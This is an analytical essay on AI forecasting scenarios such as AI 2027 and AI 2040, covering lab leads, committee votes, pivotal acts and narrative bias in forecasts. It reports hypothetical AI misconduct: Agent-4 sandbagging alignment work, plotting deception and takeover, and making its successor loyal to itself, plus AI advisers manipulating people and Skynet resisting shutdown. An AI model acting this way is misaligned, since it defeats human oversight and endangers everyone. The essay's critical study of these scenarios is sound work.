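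Companies now have stronger reasons to keep quiet, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Even a secret that consists only of ideas can last for years. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages. Academics found the same methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy delayed their spread but did not prevent it.

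Theft is a quicker way to catch up. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), American frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Unlike a permanent source inside the lab, a stolen model only brings the thief level with that system, and the thief then needs chips and researchers to keep up. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is still two months behind eight months after the theft of Agent-2.

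The leading American labs also rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for most of their advanced AI chips, so a better generation of chips reaches several of them at about the same time. A lab that sells its best coding agent speeds up its competitors' research along with its own. If it keeps the agent to itself, it gives up revenue that would help pay for its next data centre.

A lagging lab may still fail to catch up. Bostrom thinks it could fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's advances if its staff no longer understand the leader's methods or lack the technology to use them. He adds that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. This loyalty argument is weak while people still run the research, as they do at Anthropic, and would become stronger as AI takes over that work.

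### Turning capability into power

Better AI does not disarm anyone until somebody uses it to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, put this step into a simple model. The first AI system able to attack its rivals tries to disable them for good, and the next one tries to prepare a defence in time. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the second system is. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, the leader wins almost every time. If the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, while an attack takes 30, the leader wins about 0.3 per cent of the time.

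The length of the takeoff does not appear in the formula because the model assumes that it is the same for both systems. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, starts with the length of the takeoff. The two are consistent if a more advanced system needs less time to prepare an attack. A fast takeoff then favours the leader because it shortens this preparation while the lag stays the same.

The formula also shows why a lead in calendar time still matters when progress is very fast. If the attack consists of finding software flaws, a system years ahead in skill might need only days. If it requires new weapons, the leader has to build factories and run tests, and a month's lead gives it only one extra month for that work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. A superintelligence would presumably be quicker, but it would have to be extraordinarily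 quick to finish within a lead of one to nine months.

Christiano doubted that one company could decide the outcome unless AI improved very suddenly. In a 2014 reply to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about a chapter of Bostrom's book, he considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Becoming 10,000 times more productive would raise its output to about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time, but becoming only 1,000 times more productive would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

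The first part of this argument is weaker now because AI companies have become much bigger. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. The second part has held up better. Bostrom also expects governments to nationalise a project that seems close to takeoff, if they notice it in time. Christiano later agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take control from within, using AI to help with lobbying and activism.

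If the state steps in, the lead that matters is the one between countries. In the section of Situational Awareness titled *the free world must prevail*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes the same comparison and adds that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to act before the rival catches up. The United States had that incentive during its four-year nuclear monopoly but did not act on it.

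### How big the leads are

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear rival for about a year. Leads have been shorter since. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within 24 days, and each model did best on some tests. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

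These gaps are between released models, and companies decide when to release them. A lab that keeps its best system for internal use, as Anthropic has done, could be much further ahead than its customers can see.

Time lags also depend on how fast the field is moving. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lag equals a little under 4 points. At 29 points a year, the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a rival could close the same gap in under seven weeks. Anthropic's faster growth could mean it is pulling away from the others, though Naam attributes it partly to catching up.

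The AI Futures Project has changed its mind about how far ahead the leading lab would be. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues "imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain", a company they invented to avoid singling out a real one. They give no data for the range at that point in the text. In one of the project's later scenarios, OpenBrain's competitors are one month behind. In *AI 2040*, which followed, the project does not expect whoever wins the race "to have much of a lead".

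The change is smaller than it sounds, because a few lines later the AI Futures Project warns that if companies do align their AI systems, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months", with options that amount to taking over the world. The two statements are compatible if a few months is a short time but long enough for a great deal of progress. With algorithmic progress running 50 times faster, a single month would bring more than four years of progress at the old pace.

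The shorter lead matters more for safety. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can go back to safer models because it has some time to spare. A lab that is one month ahead has almost none, and the AI Futures Project does not expect the winner to slow down on its own. That makes the international agreement recommended in *AI 2040* look more necessary. The new view of leads is therefore convenient for the group's proposal, though the short gaps between real companies also support that view.

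### Why one lab is easier to write about

A scenario with one leading lab is simpler to write because it needs only one safety team, one leaked memo and one committee. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, could show a worldwide change through arguments among a few people. With five equal labs, he would have had to explain why all five made the same mistake, or follow the one that didn't. That a single leading lab is easier to write about isn't evidence about how many labs there will be.

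The economic argument for concentration is stronger. The most advanced models need so many chips that only a few companies and governments can pay for them. The leader also finds it easier to attract staff and investors, and Kokotajlo adds that it may collect more data from its users or lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. But Google can afford costs that a start-up can't, so high costs better explain why only a few labs compete than why one would win.

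A government could remove the leading lab's remaining rivals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American president uses emergency powers to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's dominance in that ending depends on a political decision as well as its head start.

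## How scenarios are built around one fateful decision

A branching scenario has a shared opening, one choice, and a separate continuation for each option. Because the world is the same up to the choice, readers tend to attribute every later difference to that choice, as they would in an experiment. That is justified only if the author changes nothing else, and *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* change much else.

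### The committee's vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) leaves the decision to a committee of ten OpenBrain leaders and government officials. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but neither has a seat on the committee.

The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Agent-3, which tests its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system perform worse, so Agent-4 may have been holding back on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to, but the probes are prone to false alarms.

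The safety researchers want to shelve Agent-4 until they know more. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would give away America's lead over DeepCent, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. Both options seem far-fetched to the people involved. The CEO suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring at almost full speed, which is roughly what happens in the race ending.

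In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears reverse the vote. But the public is already angry and the White House already frightened in the opening that both endings share. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why two members would change sides. The vote is in effect a coin toss, which is a reasonable way to write about a decision nobody can predict.

The vote also depends on the earlier luck of someone catching Agent-4 scheming. In a footnote, AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would. There would then be no memo, leak or vote, and Agent-4 would carry on.

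Even after the vote to slow down, Agent-4 keeps running while OpenBrain investigates it. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Several dozen outside experts join the alignment team and question isolated copies until they contradict one another. These contradictions finally give OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

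### What else differs between the endings

The race ending of *AI 2027* shows what its authors found most plausible, whereas the slowdown ending assumes that humans stay in control and looks for the most likely way that could happen. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they endorse few of the steps that follow. *AI 202X*, a LessWrong post that imagines other outcomes, quotes their caveat that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

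The table compares the endings on five points and asks whether the vote explains the difference.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Does the vote explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the warning | Quick fixes that make the warning signs go away | Outside experts investigate | Largely |
| Alignment of the next systems | Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself | A new training method produces the intended goals | Partly, since the method also has to work |
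| OpenBrain's computing power | No forced merger | A merger raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent | Partly, since the president and rival companies also have to agree |
| Pause agreement with China in late 2027 | None, because the president refuses | None, because neither side will give in | No difference |
| China's AI | Misaligned | Misaligned | No difference |

The slowdown is also short. By January 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the vote has set OpenBrain back about three months. In that time, the enlarged team works out how to give an AI the goals it is supposed to have. If the team had failed, the vote would only have delayed the disaster.

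Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, that racing with a misaligned Agent-4 always ends in disaster, and that a three-month delay gives the team a one-in-three chance of fixing the problem. The vote then decides the outcome in one case in six. In half of all cases Agent-4 is harmless anyway, and in the remaining third the delay is too short. Slowing down would raise the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points, which is an excellent reason to vote for it, even though the vote usually wouldn't change the outcome.

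The president also has a chance to change course in the race ending. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans want talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the president agrees. The story could have split here too. A reviewer for Inference Magazine found the national leaders' behaviour "extremely unrealistic", because great powers fear upsetting the nuclear balance and would be alarmed by a possible decisive lead. If the reviewer is right, the committee's vote matters less, because governments would probably step in after a bad one.

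A better test is to keep the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned and change the surrounding assumptions, as a variant published by the AI Futures Project does. It puts two rivals one month behind OpenBrain and drops the assumption that the company can simply shut Agent-4 down. In a reply to a comment, its author names a greater "wakeup" of the public and the government, after a warning incident and job losses, as another main difference. According to a reader's summary, humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems take the stars, which matches neither of the original endings. Because several assumptions change at once, the variant can't show which of them matters most. It does show that the same discovery can lead to a third outcome without a third choice in the vote.

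### A deal that America is wise enough to make

In *AI 2040*, governments make the central choice. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and contrasts it with four others, B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways America could respond or fail to respond.

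Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier progress, meant to last at least a few years. The other letters resemble a 2025 scheme by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*. He ranked plans by political will, with Plan A requiring enough for a long international slowdown. In Plan B, the American government secured one to three years for its companies, and in Plan C, a leading company used its lead of a few months to work on safety. In Plan D, that company was mostly unconcerned, and about ten worried employees did what they could.

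The comparison is uneven because only Plan A has a scenario this detailed. Larsen (2026) lists equally concrete scenarios for competing plans, including Plan S, as further work in *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project argues that most policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. That is a good reason to write such stories, but a plan hasn't failed this test if nobody has tried to write its story.

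The paper recommends the deal and predicts its effects, so it doesn't need to argue that the deal is likely. Its predictions only cover what would happen if governments signed the deal, and nobody will be able to check them if governments never do.

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" in the team's scenario. China's agreement has to be explained. China's leaders share some of the American worries about speed and loss of control, and an enforced tie suits them because they are behind. Neither side has to trust the other, because the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect.

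In the scenario, America signs a deal and then makes good choices for another decade. It doesn't cover a government that signs the same deal and then neglects inspections or loses interest after an election. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement also questions the starting point, since politicians would first have to accept the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence. He asks why, if they did, they wouldn't just take over the companies. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. Kokotajlo told the outlet that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

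The ten-year delay also rests on estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander gives this as one reason the deal can't last forever. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous AI easier to train in secret, and treaties tend to collapse.

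Larsen's best guess is that cutting the computing power for research tenfold would make the intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. He also cites Davidson's objection that Plan A leaves "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that the rules keep away from the most dangerous research. If the deal broke down, companies could quickly redirect the chips to that research, and the delay might end in an unusually fast takeoff.

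### Games that force players to decide

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Each player takes a role, such as the American president, an AI company or China, and decides what that actor does next. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. He began by rolling dice, because nobody yet knows what goals such an AI would have.

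The game format produces decisions whether or not the real world would. Every round ends with a handful of people announcing what they do, so a game that begins months before superintelligence yields dated choices by identifiable actors. Nobody plays the millions of managers who gradually let AI make more of their decisions. AI 2027 credits the games with forcing the team to be more concrete, which is a benefit, but the games also limit what the team considers. When readers suggested ways that Agent-4 might resist a shutdown, a co-author replied that none of them had come up in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

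A player has described two of the group's later games. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers actually expect, much as in Plan A. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not back China's counterproposal, for fear of opposing the United States. In the second, China was the one that was unusually worried and competent, the others behaved roughly as expected, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to bargain. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to try anything else. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

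Two games are very weak evidence, but comparing them is useful. The players made decisions in both, and the result depended heavily on which government the organisers had made wise. The second game also had no obvious moment of defeat. Everyone important came to rely on AI advisers, which used the conflicts between people to advance their own goals.

The setting also shaped play in games run by other organisers. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play through a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the *AGI animals wargame*, great-power moves and food supply shocks repeatedly overrode the animal advocates' plans. Facilitators of another game about AI rivalry found over 43 sessions that players kept reaching international agreements but struggled to make them last.

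### The pivotal act

In *AI 2027*, a vote by ten Americans can't stop DeepCent, a Chinese rival, from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act is a response to this kind of problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do so too, so the leader can't prevent the disaster just by holding back. He concluded that while very few groups have such a system, one of them must use it to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

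His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He did not propose doing this, but used it to show roughly how much power the act would take. He thought any AI weak enough to be safe without solving alignment would also be too weak to carry it out. The developers would therefore have to align a very powerful system on their first serious attempt, and he expected that they would probably fail.

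In the strongest version of the single-decision plot, one group's action settles the future for everyone. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. The American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, along with chips that can run nothing else, and both countries replace their old hardware. After that, no rival can start a new race. Plan A tries to get a similar result by treaty and inspection, without needing a superintelligence first.

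Critch objected in 2022 that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to disable everyone else's hardware gives governments and competitors good reason to fear it, and its own staff would have to work under a plan to attack outsiders. He also argued that even if somebody must stop dangerous projects, it need not be the company that built the first powerful AI. That company could show governments what its system can do and leave enforcement to institutions with the authority to do it. He preferred a pivotal process, in which many institutions share the work.

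Christiano objected the same year that no single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could help with safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that a misaligned system would need to grow quickly. Each contribution would lower the risk a little. He added that looking for single pivotal acts leads people to tell unrealistic stories about the future.

Yudkowsky would reply to both that governments have often seen clear warnings and done nothing useful. That is a fair worry, but his conclusion also depends on the danger arriving quickly. There may be time for only one large action if the first AI that could destroy the world comes a few months after the first that could stop its rivals. With several years between them, a government that ignores the first demonstration can still respond to a later one.

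## What a story needs from a forecast

A forecaster can give a breakthrough a 36 per cent chance of happening within two years, but a scenario writer has to decide whether it happens and on what date. That decision can put a sudden turn into a story based on a smooth forecast.

### Smooth forecasts, sudden futures

Suppose a breakthrough has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year until it happens, and would instantly raise AI capability from 1 to 10 on some scale.

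| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year | Average capability across all possible futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 59% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 8% | 67% | 7.1 |

In each possible future, capability stays at 1 until the day it jumps to 10. The chance that the jump has happened rises smoothly over time, and so does average capability across the futures. That average may be 2.8 at some point, even though capability is never 2.8 in any one future. A story in which AI leaps ahead one afternoon in year 3 is therefore consistent with the forecast. Its author expects a jump, but the date is mostly a guess.

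The same averages would fit a world with no breakthrough, where capability creeps from 1 to 2.8 to 4.2 in every future. A smooth chart of expected progress therefore can't show whether the forecaster expects a continuous takeoff. To find out, someone would have to ask the forecaster how large the biggest one-month jump is likely to be.

The author also has to pick a year. The most likely year is the first, since the breakthrough can happen in year 2 only if it didn't happen in year 1. The median is year 4, when the chance that it has already happened passes 50 per cent, so two authors could use the same forecast and set their stories three years apart.

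### The likeliest next step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by asking, for each period, what would happen next. If they had always chosen the most likely answer, the story would never have included a breakthrough like the one above, because in any given year it probably doesn't happen. Yet the chance of one within ten years is 89 per cent.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described this problem in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance each month. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63 per cent. Lifland said that the team tried to avoid writing a world that was too normal, but that it probably should have included more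 extraordinary events. However, each one would have given critics something improbable to point at.

Steps that usually go to plan cause a similar problem. Suppose that in the earlier story of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, each step takes three months if it goes to plan and a year if it doesn't.

| Steps that go wrong | Chance | Time for all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 30 months |
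| One | 27% | 39 months |
| Two | 30% | 48 months |
| Three | 20% | 57 months |
| Four or more | 12% | 66 months or more |

The single most likely story is the one without mishaps. Any story in which only one particular step goes wrong, such as the third, has a chance of less than 3 per cent. But the futures with two mishaps are together almost three times as likely as the future with none, and they take a year and a half longer. An author who writes the most likely story will therefore usually write one that is too quick.

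*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published soon after the scenario came out, calls it "unrealistically smooth". It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, who speaks only for himself. He compared the scenario's step-by-step method to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because they imagine it going to plan. Real life includes tariffs on chips, terrorist attacks, wars and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Adding a few such events would make the story as strange as real life, but its details would be less realistic because any particular event is unlikely. He thought the most likely single story had people losing control at the end of 2027, but his median date was around 2030 or 2031.

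This gap depends on surprises slowing AI down more than they speed it up. The reviewer argued that a hardware breakthrough can't speed AI up by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation would delay it. That is true of the largest surprises, but smaller ones can go either way. In the autumn of 2026, for example, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project, and the group moved its dates earlier.

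*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* seems to make the opposite complaint. In its account, most scenes follow soberly from the one before, but three or four places introduce technology from science fiction. Both criticisms can be right, since no war or terrorist attack interrupts OpenBrain's work while its technology leaps ahead. The important turns therefore come from inside one company and the committee that oversees it. If the scenario had included the ordinary run of accidents, the vote would have been one upheaval among many.

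A story also speeds up the turning points it keeps. The reader who complained about the inserted technology had never seen the White House notice a problem, gather ten people and hold a committee vote within a month. The MIRI reviewer distrusted the scene in which China "wakes up" to AI in 2026. He thinks that societies mostly change their minds gradually, and that even the release of ChatGPT persuaded most people only that AI was probably important. A sudden change of mind fits in one scene, which is easier to read than the twenty scenes a gradual change might take.

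### Why the story stayed in 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that it had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before the scenario was published. Lifland's median was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander gave his as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The year in the title was therefore no longer the median for these forecasters, though it was still Kokotajlo's modal year.

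Alexander gave that as one reason for keeping the date. The other was that it would be "annoying to change". Lifland similarly said that moving the scenario by a year, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work. The team could adjust the figures for computing power late in the process because little else depended on them. A date in a story is harder to change than one in a spreadsheet because it is tied to every model release and political reaction around it, so the story kept its date even as the forecast changed.

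Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. This description is useful, but few people would guess it from a title with a year in it.

The confusion continued after the AI Futures Project published a new model. *The Washington Post* compared the old modal year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, although his old median was 2028. The group acknowledged that the mistake was easy to make because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. The MIRI reviewer had predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and had wished for a more visible warning.

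### How the team drafted it

The drafting record is some evidence about whether AI 2027 was written towards a dramatic ending. AI 2027 says its writers weren't trying to reach any particular ending. If this is right, the extinction in the race ending followed from their assumptions, rather than being chosen first.

The record is limited, though, because it is the writers' own account and they wrote the story more than once. Lifland wrote the first draft with some help from Kokotajlo, who also contributed much of the high-level narrative. Even if everyone tried to keep an open mind, the second attempt can't have been as open as the first, because they already knew how the scrapped draft ended.

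The team also had to give one character definite motives despite being uncertain about an AI's goals. It listed several hypotheses about what an advanced AI would want and picked the one it thought most likely. In the story, the AI systems come to want power and other things that would help with almost any goal, and they value these things for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, so Agent-4's motive is much less certain than the scenario makes it look.

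According to Lifland, the team added the second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown longer than two or three months, so that survival would depend less on luck. They kept the delay after the committee's vote short because a longer one didn't seem realistic, since the United States and China would have had to behave too well.

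Alexander then rewrote several drafts, including the last. On the scenario's website, his co-authors say the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. He disclaimed any credit for the forecast, so he probably had more influence on how the turning points are written than on which ones the story includes. The MIRI reviewer admired the dramatic language of the race ending and guessed that Alexander wrote it.

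The most dramatic scene in a story may not show the most important choice. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander singled out the decision to let AI systems think and communicate in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. He hoped that real researchers facing that choice would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. This engineering decision comes months before the scenario's 6–4 vote. The vote makes a better scene, but the researchers Alexander had in mind are more likely to face the engineering decision.

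### Detail makes a story more convincing

Each event added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen. Yet people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error that Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) calls the conjunction fallacy.

In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a possible cause. In July they repeated the experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers).

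| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.36% |

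The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a break in relations was more than three times as likely as a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people find it easier to judge the chance of an effect given its cause than the chance of both happening. The first number is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second.

Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link matters. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58 per cent chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, also picked at random, only 29 per cent of another group made the equivalent mistake. The amount of detail was the same, but one man's age can't explain another man's heart attack. A scenario is a chain of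 causes and effects, so it has plenty of the kind of detail that misled the students.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached by one series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. This gives plots with a decisive moment an advantage. An author can tell the whole story of a disaster that follows from a committee's vote. If people could lose control gradually through any of hundreds of companies, armies or government agencies, each route looks far-fetched when told alone, even if together they are more probable than the vote.

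In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. He also rules out the excuse that the Istanbul forecasters read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because the people who saw that statement never saw the one that mentioned an invasion.

There are better excuses for the forecasters' answers. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion of Poland might reasonably have raised his estimate when the question mentioned one. In that case, the mistake was in the other group's figure, which was too low. The answer scale was also crude, with no option between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. And *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), which explains many such errors as random noise in people's estimates, points out that group averages can break the rule even when very few individuals do, so the Istanbul averages can't show how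 many of the forecasters were reasoning badly.

Later evidence on the wider effect is mixed. Chandrashekar, Cheng, Fong and colleagues (2021) repeated a related experiment with 1,032 people, using short descriptions of two fictional characters. They found the effect for Linda, the character in Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, but not for James.

None of these experiments tested whether detailed scenarios come true less often than people expect. They show that when a reader of *AI 2027* feels it could easily happen, that feeling is poor evidence of how probable it is. They don't show that its general outline is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. Lifland gave similar reasons for writing one, and added that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument.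 That helps if the danger is real, but a scenario would feel just as pressing if the danger were not real.

### Reversals and endings

Aristotle considered reversal, or *peripeteia*, one of the main elements of the best tragic plots. In *Oedipus Rex*, for example, a messenger comes to reassure Oedipus but reveals the truth about his birth. Aristotle also advised poets to prefer a convincing impossibility to an unconvincing possibility. A forecaster can't follow that advice, because things that seem unconvincing often happen.

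In *Narrative reversals and story success*, Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) tested whether audiences prefer stories with reversals, using 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels and 1,133 fundraising pitches. They scored each word from very negative ("disaster") to very positive ("lovely"), averaged the scores over a moving window, and counted how often the story's mood changed direction. Stories with more and larger reversals did better. Among films, going from the fewest reversals to the most was associated with a rating about 1.4 stars higher on IMDb's ten-star scale.

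Fundraising pitches are the closest of the four to AI scenarios, because their writers want readers to act. Pitches with the most reversals were about 39 percentage points more likely to reach their goal than those with the fewest. The sample was much smaller, though, and the result was less reliable when the researchers measured mood differently.

These findings give little support to the idea that a story needs one decisive moment. The average film had more than 14 reversals. Knight and colleagues also tested whether the largest or last reversal mattered especially, and found no significant effect for either. On this evidence, an author who wanted to please readers would do better to write many reversals than to save everything for a single vote.

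The effects are also small. Reversals alone accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in film ratings and 0.3 per cent in television episode ratings. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation, since successful writers may use more reversals and also do other things well. Their method tracks the mood of the words, so it could miss a cheerful account of a catastrophe, such as the holiday season in *AI 2027* when people lose their last chance of control.

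*How quantifying the shape of stories predicts their success* (Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg, 2021) treats a text as a series of points in a space of meanings, where passages on similar subjects lie close together, and measures how far and how fast the text moves. Film scripts that moved faster tended to get better ratings. When Knight and colleagues included speed in their analysis, faster films and television shows tended to have higher ratings, but faster novels tended to have fewer downloads. What works in a film may not work in a long scenario that people read on a website.

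Ratings and downloads measure what people like, so neither study shows whether stories with more reversals make better forecasts. The studies do suggest that readers may pass on the more eventful scenarios, which would make the famous ones more eventful than scenarios in general, even if every author wrote down an honest best guess. The effects in these studies are small, so it is hard to tell how much this matters for AI scenarios.

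A scenario's ending also distorts how readers see what came before it. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the literary critic Frank Kermode argued that people live in the middle of history and invent endings to give it a shape. He used the example of a clock, whose identical sounds we hear as "tick" and "tock", a beginning and an end. The vote in *AI 2027* looks decisive because one branch stops at extinction and the other at human survival. If both stories had continued for another fifty years, readers might have remembered a different turning point.

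A forecast doesn't have to end the way a story does. The MIRI reviewer guessed that most of the *AI 2027* team put the chance of superintelligence before 2045 well below 90 per cent. If he was right, most of them saw a more than 10 per cent chance that neither of the scenario's two endings would happen by then.

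## Machines that wake up, in fiction and in forecasts

In many stories about AI, the decisive moment comes when a machine wakes up. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (*Playboy*, January 1965), engineers link the world's telephone exchanges by satellite, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at once. The engineers conclude that the network has become complex enough to think. They compare it to a newborn baby, and it causes harm by playing with whatever it can reach, much as a baby might.

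Two novels followed in 1966. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (the film came out in 1970), the American government gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer called Colossus. The computer is far more capable than its designer expected, joins forces with a Soviet counterpart, and uses the missiles to make people obey. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, technicians keep adding hardware to the computer that runs a colony on the Moon until it becomes self-aware. The computer, which a repairman names Mike, likes jokes and helps the colonists revolt against Earth.

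In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military AI called Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a geometric rate, and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Skynet starts a nuclear war.

### What waking up includes

Waking up can mean that a machine begins to have experiences, becomes much more capable, acquires goals nobody gave it, or decides to act against people. Skynet does all of these so quickly that they look like a single event. Other machines do only some of them. Colossus keeps the goal its makers gave it, to prevent war, and is dangerous because it no longer needs their permission. Mike acquires a personality and then sides with the people who befriended him.

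"Consciousness" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they separate understanding, self-awareness and subjective experience, and use "conscious" only for the last. An AI could become very good at predicting its own behaviour, finding its own faults and planning around its own situation without feeling anything. Those skills can also improve gradually, so a machine need not become self-aware at a single moment.

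### Clippy's lucky night

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, imagines a fast takeoff that uses only known kinds of neural network. Its section headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and missiles launch in the "1 Month" section.

In a story by Gwern, a researcher leaves a program called HQU running overnight. HQU searches for better neural networks by trial and error, testing each on a wide range of games and other tasks. At 3 a.m. it settles on a network that represents itself as an agent in a world. "HQU now has an I," Gwern writes, though the change looks like a small bump on the researcher's graphs.

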